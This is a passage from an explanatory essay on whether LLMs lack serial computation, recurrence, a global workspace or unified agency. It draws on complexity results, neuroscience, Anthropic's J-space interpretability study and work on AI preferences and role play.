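The limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* does not cover a transformer that reads its own output. A model that writes "2, 3, 1, 2" in the cup game needs only the last number and the next swap to find each new position. Each pass does a little work, and the next pass reads the result from the text.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. The answer depends on how many tokens the model writes before it answers:

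| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| A number that grows with the logarithm of the input's length | At most slightly more |
| A number proportional to the input's length | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can compute, including the game with five cups |
| A number that grows as a fixed power of the input's length | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

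The proof that a long enough chain of thought can track five cups doesn't depend on any conjecture. The claims that a single pass can't do so, and that the chain therefore gives the model a new ability here, depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. All these results are about what a suitable network could do. Merrill and Sabharwal used a slightly unusual transformer in their constructions, and they did not show that training would produce the right connections. They also expect that the longest chains would usually be impractical with a large model.

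A network can have a loop without gaining this power. State-space models, a rival to transformers, update an internal state with every token, but Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions are still confined to TC⁰. The updates in these models allow a shortcut, much as you can find the final balance of a bank account by adding up all the deposits at once, without working out the balances in between. In experiments, a simple recurrent network with one layer learned to track swaps of five objects, while transformers and state-space models with a fixed number of layers did not. A small change to the state-space update rule removed the problem.

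Long lists of swaps therefore seem to require serial computation, in which each step uses the result of the one before, rather than recurrence as such. Common state-space models can do little serial computation despite having an internal loop, and a transformer with a chain of thought can do it without one. These theorems can therefore support the claim that LLMs lack something only when the model answers in one pass, which is not how people use most current systems for hard problems.

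### Unfolding a recurrent network

Any recurrent network that runs for a limited time has a feedforward counterpart. If the network runs for 100 steps, the counterpart consists of 100 copies of it, each connected to the next instead of back to itself. The first copy does what the network did at step one, the second does what it did at step two, and so on. The counterpart has no loops, but it gives the same outputs for any input that lasts up to 100 steps.

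In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues argued against theories that tie consciousness to recurrence. A feedforward network can produce the same outputs as a recurrent one, so an experiment that looks only at inputs and outputs, including what a person says about their experience, can't distinguish the two. Doerig and colleagues also hold that scientists can't use brain activity to decide who is conscious, because scientists are still trying to find out how brain activity produces consciousness. They conclude that the theories are false if the feedforward copy is conscious, and untestable if it isn't.

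If intelligence is a matter of behaviour, as Legg and Hutter hold, the unfolded copy is as intelligent as the original for as long as it runs, so recurrence is not a conceptual requirement. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects that equal behaviour does not mean equal mechanism, and Block would agree that the mechanism matters. But his lookup table prints replies that people wrote in advance, whereas the unfolded copy does the same calculations as the original, in the same order. It would be odd to call only one of them intelligent because some of those calculations happen in a different place.

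Unfolding leaves open whether recurrence is a natural or practical requirement. Doerig and colleagues accept that a feedforward network often needs many more neurons than its recurrent equivalent, and they think brains are recurrent because brains have to fit inside a skull. By contrast, *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes feedforward equivalents no larger than the recurrent originals.

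At the other extreme, *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unfolding a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds may take "supra-astronomical resources". That seems too pessimistic if one copy of the brain per step is enough, since 300 steps of a millisecond each would take 300 copies. But a life of 80 years would take about 2.5 trillion copies, which nobody could build. Damage would also soon make the unfolded network and the original behave differently, because damage to one copy leaves the later copies intact, while damage to the original changes every step from then on. And an unfolded network of any size eventually runs out of copies, while the original can keep running.

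A critic could reasonably conclude that no feedforward network we could build would behave like a person for long. But an LLM with a chain of thought reuses the same network for every token, so it does not need a separate copy for each step. It can continue until it reaches a limit on text length.

### What feedback does in vision

When someone sees a picture, activity first sweeps forward through a series of areas in the brain's visual system, and later areas then send signals back to earlier ones.

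The first sweep can achieve a lot. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and two colleagues showed people unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether each contained an animal. People were usually right, and their brain activity differed between photographs with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, which left little time for feedback.

Recognising harder images seems to need feedback, though extra layers could apparently replace some of it, as the unfolding argument would suggest. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues studied images that monkeys recognised easily but feedforward networks often got wrong. In the monkeys' brains, activity that identified the object emerged about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for ones that the networks also handled well, which fits the idea that feedback was helping. They also found that very deep feedforward networks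 predicted the late activity better than ordinary ones did, and so did shallower networks with loops. Doerig and colleagues give image recognition as an exception to their rule about size, because feedforward networks do it more efficiently.

So brains probably use feedback to recognise difficult images, but this is not evidence that every system has to.

### Recurrence and consciousness

Much of the interest in recurrence comes from two theories of consciousness. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that the first sweep of visual processing is unconscious and that consciousness begins when feedback interacts with it. In experiments that support his view, activity in the primary visual cortex increased when people consciously saw a figure. It did not increase when another image masked the figure or when the subject was under anaesthesia.

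The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a quantity called φ (phi). Roughly, φ measures how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. A purely feedforward system has a φ of zero, so the theory implies it can't be conscious. *When philosophical nuance matters* notes that both theories allow a machine to be conscious if its connections have the right structure.

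Neither theory supports the premise that intelligence requires recurrence. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a recent statement of Tononi's theory, contradicts it, accepting that a feedforward system can do anything a recurrent one does. It also accepts that computers with artificial general intelligence might in principle perform every function that conscious people perform, yet experience nothing.

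*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares two networks of four unreliable units. In the first, each unit reads the other three. In the second, the units form a chain in which each copies the one before. Two steps after receiving an input, either network returns it correctly about 58% of the time, whatever state the network started in. Yet φ is 0.28 bits for the first and zero for the second. If φ measures consciousness, the two networks differ in consciousness even though they do the same task equally well.

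Lamme's theory also leaves room for clever behaviour without feedback. In a common experiment, people don't notice an arrow shown very briefly before another image, but they still respond faster to a second arrow if it points the same way. A critic who thinks such unconscious processing could never amount to intelligence needs evidence about what it fails to do.

### Models that loop internally

Engineers can also add the missing loop. The model by Geiping and colleagues that identified what was too big for the jars is a recurrent-depth, or looped, model, which runs the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) reports that such models can approach the performance of much deeper ordinary models on reasoning tasks. Looped models can therefore be smaller, but the result also implies that a deeper network without loops can do the same tasks.

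Two other designs from 2025 used loops to solve puzzles with very small networks. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) explains that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two recurrent modules that run at different speeds, while the Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network to repeatedly refine its internal state and current answer.

HRM attracted attention for its results on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation tested it independently and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in place of the two modules. HRM's performance owed much more to the outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refined its answer, and to training on many altered versions of the example puzzles. The tests therefore support the value of repeated refinement, but not the claim that HRM succeeded because of its brain-like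 arrangement of fast and slow modules.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that looped models tend to repeat, in each loop, the stages of processing that an ordinary model goes through once. In many of the models, each layer's activity eventually settled into a fixed pattern. After that, further loops add almost nothing, so the number of loops can overstate how much serial thinking a model does.

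*Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (2026) tested whether extra processing alone was enough. In a model for spoken conversation, the researchers replaced some of the trained looping layers with standard ones while keeping the total depth the same. This worked little better than skipping those passes. A model trained with four loops also reasoned better overall than one trained with six, partly because the six-loop model was worse at keeping to the required format. The loops helped because they had learned something useful in training, but the experiment did not compare them with an equally deep feedforward network trained for the same job.

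A looped model no longer has to be trained from scratch. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) describes converting an existing transformer with about a billion adjustable numbers into a looped model by rearranging its layers and training it further. But looped models are still fragile and take a lot of computation to train. *Solve the Loop* cites a report that training one can take as much computation as training a feedforward model ten times its size.

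Researchers could use these models to test the objection that the token loop is too narrow. They could train two models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one that loops internally and one that writes a chain of thought. If the objection is right, the looped model should be able to learn some tasks that most people can do but that the other model keeps failing, however much it writes.

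## Global workspace

A critic may accept that an LLM can carry out enough steps one after another, but still argue that intelligence requires a global workspace and that a transformer does not have one. A global workspace makes the same piece of information available to many mental processes. For example, someone who smells smoke while reading can put the book down, remember the pan on the stove and shout a warning to whoever is in the kitchen, because memory, movement and speech can all use the information from smell.

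### The theory of Baars and Dehaene

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 as a theory of consciousness, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later described how neurons could implement it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, explain the theory in roughly these steps:

1. *Parallel work.* Specialised processes, or modules, handle sight, memory, movement and so on at the same time and fairly independently.
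2. *Competition.* The workspace has room for very little, so the modules' results compete to enter it. Strong signals have an advantage, and so does whatever the person is paying attention to.
3. *Broadcast.* The workspace sends the winning content back to the modules. Baars thought that the content stays in the workspace only if some of them respond to it.
4. *Serial processing.* The workspace combines and changes its contents step by step, as when someone does a subtraction in their head.

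Suppose a car has separate programs for its fuel gauge, navigation, speech and speed. In an ordinary design, low fuel turns on a lamp and does nothing else. If the programs shared a workspace, "fuel is low" would compete with "the song has ended" and "it is raining". If it won, the navigation program could find a filling station, the speech program could tell the driver and the speed program could slow the car down, without an engineer having to connect the gauge to each of them.

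Some well-known limits of human attention fit this account. When each eye sees a different picture, people experience one and then the other, not both at once. People who are busy with one task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla costume. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also describe a pattern of brain activity they call ignition. About a quarter of a second after a picture appears, activity either spreads suddenly across many areas and lasts, or dies away. When it spreads and lasts, the person reports seeing the picture.

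### From consciousness to intelligence

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2025) calls global workspace theory probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. The claim that intelligence requires a workspace is a further one. The usual argument for it is that a new problem may need modules that have never worked together, so they need a common place to exchange results.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), by Arthur Juliani and colleagues, describes the workspace as a shared space of fixed capacity, in which attention controls what enters and working memory holds and manipulates it. The paper argues that global workspace theory and two other theories each tie consciousness to some aspect of general intelligence in humans. A critic of AI needs a stronger claim, because a machine might achieve the same abilities without a workspace.

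Anirudh Goyal, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a more practical case in 2021 by building networks whose modules competed to write to a small shared workspace. These often did better than networks whose modules exchanged information in pairs. The design also needs fewer connections. Ten modules that communicate in pairs need 90 one-way connections (10 × 9), while ten that communicate through a workspace need 20, one in and one out for each. With 1,000 modules, the figures are 999,000 and 2,000.

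This is a good reason for an engineer to choose a workspace, and perhaps for evolution to have favoured one, but it does not show that intelligence is impossible without one. It also supports only the sharing of information, not the limit on capacity, because a workspace that could hold a million items would need the same number of connections as one that could hold four.

Chalmers questions whether a workspace needs a small capacity. He suggests that brains need a selective clearing house because too much information would overload their systems, whereas an AI with more capacity could make large amounts of information available to many subsystems at once. A critic could reply that selection is useful even when storage is plentiful, because irrelevant information misleads. In 2023 Freda Shi and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems made the LLMs of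 the time much less accurate. But a system can ignore irrelevant information without passing everything through one small store. A transformer's attention, for instance, makes a separate selection at every position in every layer.

### How much detail to put in the definition

Dehaene and Naccache say that a conscious machine would need "global availability", the capacity to select a piece of information for deeper and more flexible processing. This is informative about consciousness, but as a requirement for general intelligence it is nearly circular, because a generally intelligent system is by definition one that can use what it knows flexibly across many tasks. If an LLM fails to apply a fact in an unfamiliar setting, saying that the fact was not globally available restates the failure without explaining it.

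A structural definition avoids the problem. One appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, invited to its own research. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long list four conditions there:

- *Modules.* The system has several specialised parts that do sophisticated work in parallel.
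- *Bottleneck.* The parts connect to a workspace of limited capacity.
- *Global broadcast.* Whatever is in the workspace goes to all the modules.
- *Selection.* What enters next depends partly on what the workspace already contains.

A critic who uses this list still has to judge what counts as a module and how small a "limited" capacity is.

The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this kind of difficulty the specificity problem. We know the theory from human beings, so we have to decide how much human detail to keep when we apply it to something else. Shevlin raised the problem about consciousness in animals and machines, but it also arises for intelligence.

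If a global workspace is defined abstractly, very simple systems have one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention CMattie, a 1990s program that had a workspace of sorts and scheduled university seminars by exchanging messages with people. If CMattie counts, a workspace is far from sufficient for intelligence, and engineers can easily add one to an LLM. If the definition stays close to the brain, it may require neurons with long fibres, concentrated towards the front of the head, that ignite after a quarter of a second. Every LLM lacks those, but nobody has explained why a system would need them to prove a theorem. Dehaene and Naccache themselves consider the type of cell largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious.

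The critic therefore does best with something in between, such as the four conditions. But the critic then has to defend each condition separately, because evidence that broadcasting helps is not evidence that a bottleneck helps.

### Tasks that seem to need conscious access

One way to defend the requirement is to find things that people can do only when the relevant information is conscious. Psychologists have proposed several:

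- *Linking events across a gap.* If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone even if they never notice the connection. According to Dehaene and Naccache, learning requires conscious access once a gap of a second or two separates the tone from the puff.
- *Following an overall pattern.* After many groups of sounds in the pattern AAAAB, a group that goes AAAAA is the surprising one. A sleeping brain still reacts to the change from A to B within a group, but Dehaene and Naccache say that following the larger pattern depends on consciousness.
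- *Holding back an obvious answer.* People who consciously see a word can obey an instruction not to use it when they complete a word fragment. People who see it too briefly to notice it often use it anyway.

The evidence does not fit this list neatly. In 2017 Darinka Trübutschek, Dehaene and colleagues found that several seconds after a faint target appeared, people could say where it had been more often than chance would predict, even when they reported not seeing it. So people can sometimes retain simple information for several seconds without conscious access to it. In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people could even do simple sums unconsciously, but later attempts to confirm such findings had mixed results. All these experiments depend on people reporting accurately whether they saw something, and someone who glimpsed it faintly may say they did not.

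Even if the experiments were all sound, they would show how human brains do these tasks, and a machine might do them differently. A program of a few lines can record a tone, wait two seconds and respond without a workspace. Rabbits can also learn to link a tone and a puff of air across a gap, so that task requires far less than human-level intelligence. The critic needs harder tasks, such as planning a project, but nobody has tested whether a person could do these unconsciously because they are too complicated.

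### The *Nature* experiment of 2025

In 2025 *Nature* published an experiment by the Cogitate Consortium that tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory. Supporters of each theory had agreed beforehand on what their theory predicted. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

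Workspace theory predicted that the front of the brain would carry information about what people saw. It also predicted ignition both when a picture appeared and when it vanished, because each event changes what the person is conscious of. The researchers found information about the kind of picture in the front of the brain, and coordinated activity between frontal and visual areas. But they found less information there about some other details of the pictures, and little sign of ignition when a picture vanished.

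Integrated information theory did no better overall. It predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. The researchers found lasting activity there but not lasting synchronisation.

Defenders of global workspace theory can say that people may not have paid much attention to the moment a picture vanished. Even so, a critic of AI should not present the theory as settled neuroscience.

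The experiment has almost no bearing on intelligence. Looking at a face takes little reasoning, and every participant had an ordinary human brain, so the experiment did not compare people with and without a workspace. A workspace might still help with reasoning even if the theory is wrong about consciousness.

### Language agents

Whether AI systems lack a workspace depends on which system the critic means. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if global workspace theory is right, language agents, which are already deployed, might easily become conscious, if they aren't already. A language agent is a program that puts an LLM at the centre of separate components for tasks such as perceiving, remembering and planning.

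Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a well-known example in 2023, a simulated town with 25 characters. Each character's program stored the character's experiences as a list of sentences. Before the character acted, the program scored the sentences by how recent, important and relevant they were, and gave only the highest-scoring ones to the LLM. The memories thus competed for limited space, and the selected ones influenced what the character planned, said and did.

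Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that agents like these nearly meet the theory's conditions and that simple design changes would let them meet those conditions fully. For instance, an engineer could make every component send its results to one short shared text and read that text before doing anything else. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read the theory permissively, and someone who thinks a workspace needs ignition or modules like the brain's will not accept a shared text as a workspace.

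Their conclusion is about consciousness, but it also poses a problem for the claim that AI cannot be intelligent because it lacks a workspace. Under a permissive definition of a workspace, a programmer could add one in an afternoon. The critic could then test whether an agent with the shared text can do things that an otherwise identical agent without it cannot, as the claim predicts.

### The stream inside a transformer

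A plain LLM may already have something similar. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds its own results, so whatever one layer writes is available to all later layers. In the invited commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, describes the stream as a bottleneck between layers.

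The residual stream is a wide bottleneck, though. It is a list of thousands of numbers that every layer adds to, and information does not obviously have to compete to get in. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If the whole stream counts as a workspace, the term covers nearly every transformer and nearly everything inside it. A more interesting possibility is that only a small part of the stream behaves like a workspace.

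In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported finding such a part. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares it to the few things we are aware of while our brains also control our breathing and posture. The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), mainly examined Claude Sonnet 4.5.

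Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for ideas that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it was about to. They asked how a small change in the stream at one layer would affect what the model wrote, then or later, and averaged the answer over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the stream at one layer, and h_final is the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. J is a grid of numbers that records how much, on average, a slight change in each number in h changes each number in h_final. Multiplying h by J and applying the network's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging mostly removes words that come up only because of the peculiarities of one prompt.

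Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction in the stream. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any moment. They use the term J-space for the patterns that a few of these directions can form. The J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the stream.

### Swapping one idea for another

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new idea 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

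They then tested whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the stream. They used a separate method to find the model's representation of each unspoken idea, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part was typically only 10–15% of the whole, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, and in 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

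To test for broadcasting, the researchers made the same swap across different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as expected if many processes read the same entry. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked well for countries and badly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens does not represent them well.

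The four conditions that Butlin and colleagues list help to show how far the results go:

| Condition | Evidence in the study | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | Little | No clearly separate specialised parts |
| Bottleneck | With a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once, and one or two in any single layer | The lens may miss ideas that have no single-token name |
| Global broadcast | Later processing amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones | No feedback to earlier layers, and no proof that the content reaches every process |
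| Selection | The length of a line of text entered the J-space only when a question required it | No account of how anything gets in |

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for something like ignition by giving the model a blend of two country names. Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for evidence of this kind, and they call the study a landmark. They still see large differences between the model and the brain, including the near absence of self-sustaining activity in the model. Their enthusiasm is not surprising, because they developed the theory that the study appears to support.

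### What the reviewers doubted

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims in the invited commentary. The first is that a model has a set of ideas it can report and reason with. The second is that those ideas form a single stream, in which they affect one another and share machinery. The third is that the stream has the full structure that workspace theory describes. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the set, some signs of a stream, and too little evidence to establish the full structure.

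They also worry about how the lens works. It selects directions that affect what the model writes, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the network too, even if they have little else in common. This makes the evidence of broadcasting weaker than it looks. It does not make the whole study circular, because the method did not guarantee that replacing "spider" with "ant" would produce the right number of legs.

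Outsiders can't examine Claude's internal activity, so Nanda and two colleagues tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download. They reproduced several of the findings, some only weakly. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked at least as well as swapping that step, so the test did not show that the model was reasoning in two stages. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be because they made mistakes or because the model is less capable. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, but takes no strong position on whether it amounts to a global workspace.

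Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the architecture the theory attributes to the brain, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. They describe the lens as an approximation whose output is sometimes impossible to interpret. A critic can therefore still say that LLMs lack a workspace in the full sense, but it is much harder to maintain that they have nothing like one.

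### What the model cannot do without it

The study also offers evidence on whether flexible thinking needs a workspace, because the researchers could disable most of this one. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find a stated fact in a passage about as well as before, but it became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets.

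A narrower test showed the same division. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a well-known author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in good Spanish.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing Claude with the experiment that uses a tone and a puff of air, and Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, suggested a version that uses words. The first word of each sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river", and the number of words in between varied. Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results in which removing J-space content hurt the model's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

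These results are the closest thing to direct evidence that flexible reasoning in a machine depends on a workspace. They show that this network depends on the workspace it developed, but a different network might have learned to reason without one. To show that a workspace is necessary, researchers would have to prevent one from forming during training and find that the network never learned to reason flexibly.

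There is some evidence that a model can do part of this work outside the J-space. Removing J-space content greatly reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance on school maths problems when it had to answer immediately, but had much less effect when it could write out its steps first. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was then writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

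## Unified agency

Someone who hires an architect expects them to answer questions about buildings well, but also to try another design if the first one fails, point out problems nobody asked about, and keep working toward the same house for months. Some critics say an LLM can't work like this because it has no stable goals or beliefs and takes on whatever character the conversation suggests. They conclude that it lacks unified agency, which they consider necessary for human-level intelligence.

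Unified agency combines at least five features, which a tester can check separately:

- *Persistence.* The system pursues a goal through obstacles and tries another way when one fails.
- *Initiative.* It starts to act without a request.
- *Consistency.* Its goals and beliefs stay much the same from one situation to another.
- *Self-model.* It represents its own abilities and reasoning accurately enough to use in its decisions.
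- *Self-given goals.* Its goals come from itself, as a living thing's do, and not from a designer or user.

A system can have some of these without the rest. A chess program keeps trying to win after it loses its queen, but it never starts a game. A cat hunts without anyone asking it to, but probably knows little about its own reasoning.

The tester also has to decide whether to test the network, a single conversation or a group of agents. One network can run thousands of conversations at the same time, each with different instructions, and some of those may be agents that work together. The network might have no settled goal even if each conversation does, so a result about one of the three doesn't automatically apply to the others.

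### Why critics think it is missing

Quattrociocchi and colleagues count "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards for AGI. They say LLMs lack persistent goals and rely on people to set their tasks, judge results and correct mistakes. This claim concerns persistence and initiative, and better systems could make it false.

In *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), the AI researcher Shanahan describes what a chatbot does as role play. Because software picks each token partly at random, an LLM doesn't commit to one character when a conversation begins. Shanahan thinks it is better described as playing a set of characters at once, all consistent with the text so far. He and two colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has normally settled on an object. If a user goes back to the same point in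 a game with an LLM and asks several times what the object was, the LLM may give a different answer each time, all consistent with its earlier replies.

Shanahan adds that a simple chatbot has no body, no personal history and no memory of its own life, so it has no self worth preserving and is only playing a part if it says it wants to survive. He is less dismissive about goals. When an assistant plans and makes a purchase for a user, someone really receives the item, and he sees little difference in that narrow case between playing an agent and being one. He expects a longer lifetime and a lasting memory to reduce the difference further.

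That concession makes role play a weak argument against intelligence. An actor who plays a mathematician usually can't prove theorems. If an LLM playing a mathematician writes a correct new proof, it has done the mathematics, even if we can't say whether to credit the network or the character. Role play is a better reason to distrust what an LLM says it wants.

Other critics start from biology. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set three conditions for autonomous agency:

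- *Individuality.* The system produces or sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- *Normativity.* Some things are good or bad for it because of what it needs to keep going.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* It is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and it adjusts them to suit those needs.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it lives on sugar and can die of poison, and it does the swimming itself. A hospital patient may also get what they need, but through a nurse's actions rather than their own.

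Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions. People build and maintain it, its training objective comes from outside, and it doesn't fall apart if it does a task badly. They say it meets the third only partly because it waits for a prompt, but they accept that memory, tools and planning loops make such systems less passive. They also say that an LLM never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. That is no longer true of many deployed systems, such as coding agents that test and fix their own programs.

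*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) applies a similar argument to AGI. Organisms manufacture their own parts, so each has at least one goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. An algorithm gets its goals from the people who supply its instructions and data, so it always acts on someone else's behalf. Jaeger concludes that LLMs will never set their own goals, and he predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biology laboratory.

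### Whose goals they are

Self-manufacture is not a circular requirement, because a biologist can check whether a cell makes its own membrane without asking whether the cell is intelligent. Connecting self-manufacture to intelligence is harder. Jaeger defines general intelligence by seven abilities, one of which is "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". Anything that can't set its own goals therefore lacks general intelligence by definition, and the facts about cells only explain why machines can't set them. Legg and Hutter's definition also requires pursuing goals, but it doesn't matter who chose them. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to do intellectual work has no reason yet to require either setting or pursuing goals.

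Barandiaran and Almendros avoid this problem by concluding only that LLMs are not autonomous agents. They accept that LLMs produce results much like those that require high intelligence in people. Their example of the bacterium also shows that autonomous agency is far from sufficient for intelligence. They point out that minds arose in nature through the evolution of agency, not through chess, but this concerns how animals became intelligent, and a machine might become intelligent in another way.

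Much also depends on the word "own". The claim that an agent must have its own goals could mean any of these:

- *Nobody else caused it to have them.* People fail this test, because evolution gave us hunger, and parents and teachers gave us many of our other aims.
- *They are part of the system now and guide what it does.* A delivery robot that finds a way round a locked gate might pass, whoever installed its goal.
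- *They arise from the system's need to keep producing itself.* Bacteria pass, and present computers fail.

Jaeger can exclude machines only by using the last meaning. Even then, engineers might one day build a robot that finds its own power and makes its own spare parts, and he would have to say how much self-manufacture is enough. It is also unclear why making spare parts would make the robot better at physics. Jaeger answers that an algorithm exists in a world of well-defined data, so it can't handle ambiguous problems or find new ways to frame them. That is a prediction about performance, and the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions or a stated aim, are some evidence against it. Jaeger could reply that the games, played on a grid of coloured cells, are still a small and well-defined world.

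### Intelligence without unity

Chen and colleagues compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which has intelligence without initiative. An imaginary case like this shows at most that initiative isn't a conceptual requirement for intelligence. It doesn't show that persistence is unnecessary, because finding the answer to a hard question means trying several approaches and dropping the ones that fail.

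In the 1980s the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients who resemble the oracle. The patients had damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. Left alone, they might sit for hours doing nothing, and some said their minds were empty. Yet they could carry out complex tasks when prompted, and their scores on intelligence tests were often close to normal. These cases are good evidence that someone who is already intelligent can lose most of their initiative and still reason well. They don't show that a mind could develop without initiative, because the patients had grown up with ordinary initiative.

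The best-known cases bearing on consistency are people with split brains. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others flashed words to such patients. The patients could say a word that appeared to the right of where they were looking, but when it appeared to the left, they often said they had seen nothing, while their left hand picked out the matching object. Each half of the brain seemed to have its own perceptions and to be able to act on them.

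Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this view in 2017. They tested two patients who could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared and where, across their whole field of view. But the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent. Other researchers have replied that one half of the brain may have been signalling to the other, for example through small body movements.

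Split-brain surgery usually has little effect on verbal intelligence and problem solving. This counts against a strict requirement of unity whether the surgery produces two agents or leaves one. If it produces two, then dividing an agent does little harm to these abilities, and if it leaves one, that agent can reason well without bringing all its perceptions together. But a critic can say that each half is still a unified agent, so the cases don't show intelligence without any unity.

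People with dissociative identity disorder alternate between personalities that may differ in name, tastes and apparent memories, yet many study or hold jobs. The personalities are less separate than they seem. In experiments by Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues, patients who said they remembered nothing another personality had learned still showed signs of remembering it. The disorder can also badly disrupt people's lives, which suggests that consistency matters more for managing one's life than for answering questions.

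Organisations can do intellectual work that no member could do alone, such as designing an airliner. Their goals can also be inconsistent even if every member's are consistent. Suppose three directors vote on projects A, B and C. Ana ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, the board prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its preferences are circular.

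The same example supports a more modest claim, that an agent needs unity for long projects but not for short answers. If the directors vote again every month, they can always find a majority for replacing the current project, and they will never finish anything. An agent with circular goals could waste a year in the same way, even if it gave excellent advice on any single day. The claim seems right, but a long project needs unity only in the sense that decisions must last. A board can achieve that with written plans and a rule against reopening old votes, without becoming a single self.

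### Consistent choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether LLMs have consistent preferences. They took 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 LLMs to choose between pairs of them. The LLM had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped, and then gave each outcome a score with an average μ and a spread σ. The chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then:

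P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ, the standard bell-curve function, turns the number in brackets into a probability. If the average for x is higher by 1 and both spreads are 1, the LLM should choose x about 76% of the time.

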